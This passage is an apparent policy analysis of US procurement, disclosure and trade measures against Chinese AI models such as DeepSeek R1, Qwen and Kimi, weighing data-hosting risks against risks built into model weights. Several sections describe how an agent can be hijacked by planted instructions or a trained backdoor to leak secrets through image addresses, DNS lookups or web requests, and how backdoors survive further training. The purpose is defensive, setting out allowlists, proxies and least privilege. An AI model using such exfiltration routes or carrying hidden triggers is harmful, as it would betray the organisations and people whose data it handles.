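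The criterion about compelled disclosure addresses hosted-service risk, and moving a foreign model to an American operator could satisfy it. The criterion about who developed the core model also addresses risks in the weights. A DeepSeek model hosted on Azure might meet the first criterion but would fail the second if officials considered DeepSeek to be under Chinese control.

Companies objected to this version too. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that opposed the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's head of external affairs, wrote that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." ACT (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to exempt developers of open models who don't host a service.

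Andrews's principle works well for hosted-service risk, because a developer that never receives the government's data can't leak it. But it doesn't cover the risks in the weights, because a developer can train a model to write insecure code without ever seeing a customer's prompt. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial interest here, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models and Microsoft offers DeepSeek's models to its customers.

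The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued it as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is an important feature, but not when a contractor uses a model only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

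The final version distinguishes between two kinds of open model. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a *fully open model* has public structure, weights, code and training data. An *open-weight model* has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. The clause still contains requirements on foreign origin, ownership and control, which the main contractor must pass on to subcontractors for an open-weight model but not for a fully open one. R1 is an open-weight model because DeepSeek hasn't published its training text.

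This distinction makes more sense than the Australian states' condition about a model's "entire codebase", because someone with the training data can at least search it for poisoned examples. The search is still hard, since a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. A dishonest developer could also publish clean data that it had not used. To be sure, an inspector would have to train the model again and compare the results, which is very expensive for a large model.

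The GSA clause also lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a significant change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. These provisions apply to both American and foreign models. They address weaknesses in the weights and unannounced changes an operator makes to the service, if the agency has people who can run the tests and understand the results.

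### Reasons to exclude a developer

A rule that excludes a whole company is easy to explain to hundreds of purchasing officers. An officer who sees DeepSeek's name on a product can reject it without asking where the servers are, who can read the logs, whether the machine is offline or which version of the weights it runs. To approve each use separately, an agency would need someone to answer those questions initially and after every update. Small agencies in particular may have nobody who can do this.

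This argument is convincing for products that carry DeepSeek's name, which are easy to find. It is much weaker for other companies' products that contain DeepSeek's weights, because an officer has to know where a model came from to apply the order. A derivative model may have a new name and an American supplier. Udinmwen calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge, and the contractors who might know a model's origin don't have to carry out an audit.

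Supporters of exclusion can also argue that nobody can prove a model has no hidden behaviour. This is true of every language model, so it supports excluding DeepSeek's models only if they are more likely than its American rivals' models to contain it. An American official has good reason to believe they are, but the public grounds for that belief are China's motive and legal powers rather than any known case of hidden behaviour.

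Whether that extra risk justifies exclusion depends on what the agency would use the model for. Let *d* be the extra yearly chance of sabotage from choosing DeepSeek instead of an American model, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the yearly cost of using the American model instead. If the agency cares only about average losses, exclusion is worthwhile when

*d* × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, an American model costs $200,000 a year more than a foreign one. If sabotaged code could cause $500 million of damage to a power grid, excluding the foreign model is worth the money once it raises the yearly chance of that damage by more than 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. If the worst result is $1 million of damage from bad summaries, the threshold is 20 percentage points. A blanket exclusion is therefore much easier to defend for critical software than for office work on an isolated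 machine. An official especially afraid of rare disasters would exclude the model at lower probabilities in both cases.

Another reason to act early is that a product gets harder to remove as agencies come to depend on it. Replacing a model can be as simple as changing its name in a program, but only if nothing else relies on how it behaves. An agency that has fine-tuned R1 on its own files, adjusted hundreds of prompts to suit it and tested the results would have to redo much of that work.

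GSA's clause limits a contractor's liability for these costs, which suggests they can be large. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the affected order, Will reports. On a $2 million order, the limit would be $500,000, and the agency might have to pay anything above it. There appears to be no public count of DeepSeek products in civilian agencies, so it is hard to tell whether Homeland Security's ban prevented an expensive dependence or covered products that hardly anyone used.

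### Costs and China's objection

Agencies lose access to some of the cheapest capable models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, told lawmakers that open-weight models lower the cost of AI across many industries. The group's members have an interest in cheap models, but the cost comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, which has no such interest, supports the same conclusion. Other open-weight models are available, so the loss to an agency is the difference between DeepSeek's model and the next best one.

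Exclusions also burden contractors, who have to look for an excluded model in everything they use for federal work. Before any formal order against Anthropic, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to inventory the company's technology in their contracts, subcontracts and commercial business, and to plan for replacing it. A large company can give this job to its lawyers, but a small software firm may find it easier to avoid open-weight models altogether.

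Homeland Security could have given civilian agencies a narrower order that immediately banned DeepSeek's app, its interface and any product that sends data to the company, and required agencies to test DeepSeek's weights before using them on computers they trust. The order could also have barred the weights from critical software. It would have matched the published reasons better, but it would have needed more technical staff and more checking, and some agencies would have made mistakes. Supporters of the broader ban who don't trust agencies to identify safe uses can reasonably prefer to lose some of those uses.

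China objected to the order on the day Homeland Security published it. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues", according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites. China has its own security assessments for AI services, so it can't easily object to security reviews in general.

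The surrounding politics give some support to the charge that the order is about trade. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and Homeland Security's cyber agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. But Mullin had signed the order more than six weeks earlier, and it doesn't mention that complaint.

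Mao's objection is weak where the order keeps officials' prompts off servers in China, because Chinese law lets the authorities demand those prompts. It is harder to dismiss where the order makes an agency delete R1 from a computer with no network connection, because the only published reason for that requirement is one sentence in the order about what the models "may contain".

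## Cases in which the two kinds of risk mix

Running a model's weights yourself fully removes the danger only if no data reaches the developer, the host is trustworthy, the model has no way to send data out, someone checks its outputs, and nothing later ties the user to the developer. People who object to deleting R1 from an isolated computer often argue that running the weights yourself removes the danger, and an office machine that only summarises memos can come close to meeting all five conditions. Most products that companies build on Chinese weights meet only some of them.

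### When running the weights yourself is safe

Running downloaded weights does not itself send data to DeepSeek, but the program that runs them might. Some tools can use either a local model or DeepSeek's hosted one, and an employee who picks the wrong setting sends a memo to DeepSeek while believing it is being processed locally. A technician can prevent this by keeping DeepSeek API keys out of the program and blocking DeepSeek's addresses on the network.

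People also say they run a model themselves when they run it on a rented server. The cloud company then controls the hardware, and its staff may be able to read the data on it, depending on the contract and the encryption. A ministry that runs the model on its own machine is the host, but it still has to trust its administrators and protect its logs.

Weights can't open a network connection, but a chatbot without tools can still leak data if its chat window loads pictures automatically. A hijacked model can write a picture's web address and add a sentence from a memo it was given to the end. When the reader's browser requests the picture, it sends that sentence to whoever runs the address. The reader may notice only a broken image. A ministry can prevent this by disconnecting the computer, or by using chat software that shows addresses as plain text and giving the model no tools that reach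 the network.

Checking the outputs works only if the reviewer can recognise an error and has time to look for one. A civil servant who has read a memo will probably spot an invented figure in a summary of it, but she could easily miss an omission. If she asked for the summary because she had no time to read the memo, the summary goes unchecked. Software is harder still to check, because ordinary tests confirm that a program does what the customer asked for and can miss a security hole.

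A downloaded copy keeps working whatever happens to its developer, but a company that has built a product around a model will usually want the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Neither step would disable existing copies, so a user who can stay on the old weights, or move to another developer's, is fairly independent.

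The two committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The comparison works best when a company has heavily adapted a model and passed it on in other products. The committees warn that replacing such copies can take months and that they are harder to find than equipment.

### DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud

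When a ministry uses R1 on an American cloud, harm can come from how the host handles the data or from how R1 was trained. Harm from training usually occurs when someone relies on a bad answer. The ministry therefore needs a contract that limits how long the host keeps prompts and bars it from changing the model without notice. The ministry also needs to run its own tests of the hosted model.

The cause of a bad answer can be hard to identify afterwards. If a summary of a memo leaves out a paragraph about Taiwan, the cause may be R1's original weights, the host's fine-tuning or the host's content filter. Technicians can investigate by running the same memo several times on an unmodified copy of the weights and checking whether the summaries keep leaving out the paragraph. They need a record of the prompt, settings and model version to do this.

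Investigating the weights requires a record of every prompt, but that record includes any confidential memos users submitted, so keeping it makes a data breach more damaging. One compromise is to keep full prompts for a few weeks on a system the host can't read, and after that to keep only the settings and version numbers.

### A coding agent with a network connection

A software company might download a Chinese model, run it on its own server and connect it to a coding agent that can read the company's files, run commands and fetch web pages. Because the company hosts the model itself, the model's developer receives nothing in normal use. The agent can still leak data if it has access to a secret, something prompts it to send the secret, and it has a route out of the company's network.

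In a hijacking, an attacker gets the agent to leak data by planting instructions in text it reads. For example, the attacker might hide an instruction in the notes that come with a free software package. An agent that reads the notes while installing the package could then find the company's cloud password in a settings file and send it to the attacker's server in a web request. The attacker doesn't need any connection to the model's developer.

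With a backdoor, the behaviour is already in the weights. The trigger could be as ordinary as a folder name, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. The company could then lose data to the developer, or to an outsider who poisoned the developer's training text, without ever having used a hosted service. If the backdoor always contacts the same server, though, everyone else can block that server's address once one victim discovers it, because nobody can change the address in weights already downloaded.

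If the agent reads only files that the company's own staff wrote, strangers have far fewer chances to hijack it, but a backdoor could still activate. Restricting where the agent's machine can send data works against both. The usual method is an *allowlist*, a short list of addresses that the machine may contact, with a firewall blocking all others. This is much stricter than the Czech exemption, which blocks only the developer's servers.

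An allowlist can also have gaps. Programmers will want a code-sharing site on it, and an agent that can download from such a site may be able to upload a file to a public page there. Even looking up an address can leak data, because the agent can put a secret into the domain name it looks up. A domain name can be about 250 characters long, more than enough for a 40-character key. An alarm that reacts only to large transfers would miss a leak that small.

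The company can close most of these gaps by sending all the agent's traffic through a *proxy*, an intermediate server that looks up only approved domain names, permits downloads and refuses uploads. This makes the agent less convenient, since a person has to publish its finished work.

No filter is perfect, so the company should also limit what the agent can reach. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, meaning that each program gets only the access its task requires. If the settings file holds a password that expires in an hour and opens only a database of invented customers, a thief who gets it gains very little.

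Homeland Security's order encourages interim controls such as traffic monitoring, which suit a networked agent well. An agency would be mistaken to drop them after replacing DeepSeek with an American model, because attackers can hijack American agents too.

Customer-service agents are especially exposed to manipulation because strangers write to them. Airbnb, the short-term rental platform, has used Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner requested documents and briefings from Airbnb and other companies. If such an agent can search every booking, a guest might trick it into revealing where another guest is staying.

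A rental platform can prevent this with software outside the model that checks who is writing and gives the agent only that person's bookings. A guest who hijacks the agent then learns nothing new. The platform can also require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount. Both measures work even if the model is untrustworthy, so its nationality matters much less.

### A derivative under another name

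In March 2026, news came out that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Cursor's launch announcement had not mentioned Kimi, and customers learned of it from people outside the company. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company to explain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

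Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had permission to use its model through a commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for others. If Fireworks runs Composer 2 for Cursor, customers' code goes to American companies and not to Moonshot. Customers can still be affected by behaviour that Moonshot trained into the weights. A coding model can do harm when someone relies on the code it writes, or through its actions over the network when it works as an agent.

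Kimi K2.5's licence has a clause that could help customers learn that a product is built on the model. A company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the Kimi name prominently. But smaller companies don't have to, and a large one might negotiate different terms.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training. The Decoder adds that this training is why the model's benchmark results differ from Kimi's. Cursor's large share of the computing power is a poor guide to how much of Kimi's behaviour remains.

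Further training changes a model mainly in response to the training examples. If Moonshot had planted a backdoor and none of Cursor's examples contained the trigger, nothing in Cursor's training would have directly penalised the triggered behaviour. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived even training meant to remove them. Long training on clean text may weaken a backdoor, but a buyer can't tell whether it did so enough from the share of computing power spent on further training.

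A small amount of training can also greatly change a model's visible behaviour while leaving part of what produced it in the weights. Perplexity's modest retraining of R1 stopped it censoring its answers to the questions researchers tried, but a compressed copy of a smaller version refused some subjects again.

A buyer should ask which model and version a product is based on, then run the same tests on the parent and the derivative. If the parent writes insecure code for certain customers and the derivative doesn't, the extra training has probably helped. These tests will miss rare triggers, so a derivative that works as an agent needs the same limits on access and outgoing traffic as its parent. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice if it changes the base model, because the test results would no longer apply.

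### An American model that learned from DeepSeek's answers

An American company can train its own model on R1's answers without using R1's weights. People who use the finished model send no data to DeepSeek. If the company obtained the answers through DeepSeek's interface, DeepSeek saw the company's prompts, but that exposure ended when the company stopped sending them. Any remaining risk comes from what the new model, called the *student*, learned from R1, its *teacher*, and causes harm mainly when people rely on the student's answers.

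DeepSeek's own distilled models provide some evidence about what passes from teacher to student. They censored almost nothing in English. DeepSeek built one version from Alibaba's Qwen, so the propaganda that Frank found in that version's Chinese answers may have come from Alibaba's training.

CrowdStrike found that the version based on Meta's Llama often showed R1's coding bias more strongly, which is better evidence that distillation can pass on unwanted behaviour. Meta is unlikely to have trained its model to write worse code for Uyghur groups, so the bias probably came from R1's answers. Testing the original Llama with the same prompts would show whether this is right. The censorship may have transferred less because DeepSeek's training examples were mostly reasoning problems, such as maths and code, with few political answers to copy.

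A student model can also pick up traits from text unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

A short calculation explains why a shared starting point matters. Say the teacher began as a copy of the student, and its maker then changed its weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any given text, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this change points in the same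 direction as *d*, multiply the two together:

*d*ᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *η*|*Jd*|².

The result is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the models started from unrelated weights, because the difference between their weights is then not small.

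Llama and R1 started from different weights, so this hidden route probably matters little for an American model built on Llama. It matters more if a company trains one derivative of R1 on another's answers. The company could remove every political answer from the training text and still pass on a political slant.

Filtering the teacher's answers before training makes sense for an ordinary student such as a Llama model. The company can leave out political subjects, run a security scanner on the code examples and discard those that fail. It should then test the student in both Chinese and English. A user who doesn't know how the company made the model can also run these tests.

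The origin of a distilled model's behaviour can be hard to trace. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that American AI companies and the federal government have accused DeepSeek of systematically distilling American models. Some of what an American student model learns from R1 may therefore have originated in an American model.

### Code that outlives the model

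Suppose a contractor's programmer uses R1 to write an appointment system for a public hospital, then deletes R1 and delivers the finished program. If R1 left the administrator's page open to anyone, the page is still open, even though no Chinese model runs in the hospital and no patient data goes to DeepSeek. The flaw comes from the model's training, and it reaches the hospital because the programmer relied on the code.

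Reviewing the code matters more here than deleting the model. At the rates CrowdStrike measured, 190 of every 1,000 programs R1 writes would be vulnerable with neutral prompts, and 272 with prompts about a customer in Tibet. If reviewers caught 80% of the vulnerable programs, a figure chosen only for illustration, 38 and about 54 would remain. The reviewed programs from the Tibet prompts would then include far fewer vulnerable ones than the unreviewed programs from neutral prompts, about 54 compared with 190.

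This calculation applies only to accidental flaws, since a saboteur would try to write flaws that reviewers miss. Someone other than the programmer should review the code, with the help of automated scanners. The contractor should also record which model wrote which parts. If researchers later discover that a model makes a particular mistake, the hospital can check the parts that model wrote.

The programmer may also have created a hosted-service risk that reviewing the finished program won't reveal or fix. If she used DeepSeek's app, she may have pasted in an old password or a description of the hospital's network. DeepSeek may still have that text after she deletes the app. The hospital can change the password, but changing its network layout is much harder.

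### The reach of "developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The phrase "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" in Homeland Security's order determines how many of these five cases the order reaches. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article written by an AI model, points out that the order neither defines "implementations" nor uses the word "weights".

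On a narrow reading, the phrase covers products that contain DeepSeek's weights or send text to a DeepSeek model. On a broad reading, it covers anything made with a DeepSeek model's help. The readings lead to different results only for distilled models and finished code.

| | Source of the remaining risk | Main path of harm | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's weights on an American cloud** | The host's conduct and DeepSeek's training | Reliance on answers | Covered | Covered |
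| **Coding agent on self-hosted DeepSeek weights** | Hijacking or a backdoor | Network connection | Covered | Covered |
| **Renamed derivative of a DeepSeek model** | Behaviour that survived further training | Reliance on answers, or the network if it is an agent | Probably covered | Covered |
| **American company's model distilled from R1** | Behaviour copied from R1's answers | Reliance on answers | Not covered | Covered |
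| **Program written with R1** | Flaws in the code | Reliance on the program | Not covered | Covered |

The order's ban on DeepSeek products probably covers DeepSeek's own distilled Llama models however officials read the phrase, because DeepSeek made them. Composer 2 falls outside the order on either reading if Kimi is the only Chinese model it derives from, because DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, as CyberScoop points out. An agency could therefore have to remove an American model trained on R1's answers but be allowed to keep one built directly on Moonshot's weights.

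The wording favours the broad reading. An implementation usually means a working version of some software, so a programmer who writes an appointment system with R1 has developed it using one. This reading depends on the word "developed". The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) omits that word when it summarises the order as covering third-party products "using DeepSeek implementations". Under that wording, the order would not cover the appointment system.

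The order's reasons favour the narrow reading. They mostly concern data that may reach China, and the finished program sends none there. The remaining reason is that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the program doesn't contain a model. A vulnerable model may still write vulnerable code, which is a good reason to inspect the program. Under the broad reading, though, agencies would have to remove the program even if an inspection found nothing wrong.

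The broad reading would also be almost impossible to enforce. Modern programs contain many free packages that strangers wrote. If a program uses 200 packages, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing code written with DeepSeek's help, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a rare practice could affect most large programs. The packages' writers may not remember which model they used.

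Contract lawyers do not seem to have published an interpretation of the phrase. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gave advice on a similar problem in July, after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic. It warned that some requests for information went beyond contractors' obligations, and that some contracts did not contain the relevant supply-chain clause. It advised contractors to answer precisely by identifying the contract, the clause, the product, where they use it and whether that use is part of performing the contract.

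If asked about DeepSeek, the hospital's contractor could likewise say that a programmer used R1 for certain parts of the program, that no DeepSeek model runs in it, and who reviewed the code. If the contract contains the clause on exclusion orders, the contractor should also ask the agency in writing how it reads the phrase. A plain "no" would be risky, because an official who favours the broad reading might consider it false.

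A 2025 Senate bill from Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen deals with the programmer's work more directly. CyberScoop's *Senators move to quash the use of Chinese AI system* reports that it would bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek for any activity related to a federal contract. If the programmer's work on the hospital's system were under a federal contract, the bill would clearly stop her from using R1 for it, even on an isolated machine. But the bill regulates the contractor's conduct, so it would not obviously require an agency to remove a program she had finished before the ban.

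Homeland Security could remove most of the doubt by limiting the phrase to products that contain, modify or call a DeepSeek model. This would still cover the American cloud, the coding agent and the renamed derivative. Agencies would then have to judge distilled models by testing them and finished programs by reviewing their code, as they should for products from any country.

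## Disclosure, testing and trade rules for private companies

US law allows American companies that do no federal work to use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs part of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. In 2026, the Trump administration and members of Congress considered several ways to influence these companies. Some of these measures would do little to protect data or prevent harm from the weights, because they have other aims.

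### What a public notice would tell customers

In November 2026, three people told Reuters that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed the plan, which aimed to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear how much support the idea had or whether it would become a formal rule.

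Customers would learn very little about either kind of risk from a notice that read only "we use Qwen". Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, so Alibaba doesn't receive guests' messages. A travel company that sent all its guests' messages to Alibaba's own interface could post the same notice. To cover hosted-service risk, the notice would have to name the operator and the country where it keeps the data. To cover risks in the weights, it would also have to describe what the company uses the model for, because a hijacked agent that can issue refunds is more dangerous than a tool that sorts photographs.

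John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the plan and correctly noted that risks remain even if companies run the models on their own infrastructure. A notice wouldn't reduce those risks. A guest who learns that Airbnb uses Qwen can book elsewhere, but can't test the agent or limit what it can do. The plan would therefore work mainly by embarrassing companies, and would push them towards American models even if those were no harder to hijack.

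Officials would also have to decide what counts as use. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A $5,000 threshold would spare companies from listing every small experiment. But it might also exempt a model that processes customers' addresses, because some models cost so little to run.

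Companies might challenge the rule as compelled speech. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule that made retailers label meat with its country of origin. The same year, it struck down the part of another rule that made companies say their products had not been found "conflict free". A plain statement that Alibaba developed a model resembles the meat label. A notice implying that data was at risk when it never left the United States would be easier to challenge.

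### What the House committees found

Two days after Reuters reported the plan, the House Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar's committee published the results of their seven-month investigation. They began in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. Their staff examined the companies' documents, written answers and internal model evaluations. They also received classified briefings and met privately with agencies, industry and researchers.

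This method provides good evidence about three companies but can't show how typical they are, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". The investigation's scope also seems to have narrowed. It initially covered "API-accessible systems" as well as open weights, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), but the final findings concentrate on open weights.

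The committees' first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one company may download a file once and serve millions of people with it, while another's software downloads the same file every night. Spending is no better a measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

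The second finding is that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. The top American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models. The third is that much of China's apparent progress depends on copying American models and that American firms also sell training data to Chinese developers. The fourth is that Beijing promotes open weights to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

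Only the fifth finding is mainly about what the models themselves might do. It covers insecure code and how easily the models can be misused for hacking. The committees cite an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The committees spend about seven pages on dependence and five on the models' risks. They accept that running the models in the United States makes it much less likely that users' data will go directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Their case against companies like Airbnb therefore rests mostly on dependence, copying and risks in the weights.

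IANS reports that the committees found Chinese military tenders calling for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and that they pointed out that large American companies use some of the same model families. This overlap is weaker evidence of risk to those companies than it sounds, because any army can download a published file, and what the Chinese army does with its copy does not affect DoorDash's.

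### Keeping a record of a model's origin

The recommendations grouped under "Know What Is Running" may be the most useful of the committees' 12. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they include a standard for recording where models come from and an *AI bill of materials*. A software bill of materials lists the packages in a program. An AI version could list the base model, its exact version, any further training and any other models whose answers the developer used.

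With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known from the start that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. If researchers later discovered that Kimi K2.5 wrote insecure code for certain customers, a bank could search its records for every product containing the model. Without the lists, it would have to ask each supplier, and some might not know. A bill of materials therefore helps with risks in the weights more than a public notice does, because it reaches a buyer who can test, restrict or replace the model.

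An auditor could check part of the list by comparing two models' weights. Developers start training from random numbers, so the corresponding weights of two separately trained models usually have a correlation close to zero. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the correlation between a parent model and its derivative stays close to one. The auditor would need both sets of weights, and Cursor keeps Composer 2's private. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that a company had trained its own model on R1's answers, because such a model never contained R1's weights.

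Government agencies could use these records too. Reuters reported in September that a US government website used one of Alibaba's models to help people search proposed federal regulations. The regulations are public, so they contained little that could leak, but a poor or slanted search could still omit a relevant rule that someone wanted to comment on.

The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would apply to private companies such as electricity suppliers. Limiting this ban to high-risk functions makes sense because sabotage could do the most damage there.

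### Trade law and files that anyone can download

The Commerce Department's Entity List bars companies from exporting American goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a named foreign firm without a licence. It doesn't stop Americans from receiving things from that firm, so they can still download models from Z.ai, which is on the list. Listing Z.ai may make it harder for the company to get chips for its next model, but it doesn't affect the data its service collects or the weights it has already published.

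Commerce's newest chip rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, has the same limitation. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the training of future models.

*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened a stronger measure, sanctions on Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Full blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to do almost any business with a developer, including paying to use its programming interface. American websites would probably remove its models. But a company that had already downloaded the weights under a permanent free licence could probably keep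 running them, because this involves no new dealings with the developer. A large user that owed the developer fees would have more trouble.

Since 2019, Commerce has also been able to ban or restrict dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. In 2024 it used this power to stop Kaspersky from selling antivirus software or sending updates to American customers. Antivirus software quickly becomes useless without updates, so the ban gave existing customers a strong reason to switch, even though Commerce did not penalise them for continuing to use it. R1 works without updates, so to stop companies from using copies they already have, Commerce would have to forbid them to run the model and then find any that still did.

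Such a ban might also fail in court. The 2019 power rests largely on an emergency law from 1977, which exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A company could argue that a freely published file of weights is informational too, although a judge might decide that it works more like a machine.

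Lawfare describes another idea from the same debate, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Several signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but liability for hosts could also make users' data less safe. If Microsoft stopped offering DeepSeek's models, a small company without its own servers might turn to DeepSeek's cheap interface and send its data to China.

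| Measure | Developer's own service | New downloads | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity List** | Still available | Still available | Still usable |
| **Blocking sanctions** | Illegal to pay for | Legally risky | Probably still usable |
| **Commerce's power over foreign technology** | Commerce could ban it | Commerce could ban them | Usable unless Commerce forbids running them |
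| **Liability for hosts** | Still available | Probably still available | Usable on a company's own machines, but harder to run on a cloud |

### Punishing distillation

Bessent's threat was about copying, and so is the September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of breaking American developers' terms of use to collect training data. They describe resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and premium subscriptions that Chinese developers bought in bulk and shared among their staff.

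Punishing distillation is mainly a way to protect American companies' investments, though it could indirectly reduce misuse by slowing the development of Chinese models that are good at hacking. If DeepSeek stopped copying Claude, it would still store users' prompts in China, and R1's weights would be the same.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. Fedasiuk, who also wants to punish the fraud, thinks distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe, and attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained the model with rewards. The agencies also say in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek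 could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the agencies give. This discrepancy is a reason to want better evidence before imposing sanctions, though it doesn't show that the campaigns never happened.

Congress has also considered penalties for copying AI models. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill that would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist. Later that April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign companies that extract key features of American models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless.

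Fedasiuk argues that the government should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. Every major developer distils models, and any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, so a general ban would be unenforceable. This limit is sensible, and it would also protect the American company in the earlier example that trains its own model on R1's answers.

One of the advisory's recommendations could create a new hosted-service risk. It suggests that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, but some of the customers they suspect will be innocent. A safety researcher who sends thousands of odd prompts, for example, could easily look like a distiller. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million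 accounts, the detector would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 91% of the accounts that received altered answers would belong to honest customers. If companies blocked suspicious accounts instead, the owners would at least know and could complain.

### Dependence and China's export proposal

The House committees worry that American companies will come to rely on Chinese models and then find them expensive or unavailable. DoorDash's answers suggest that the risk depends on how a company uses a model. It estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

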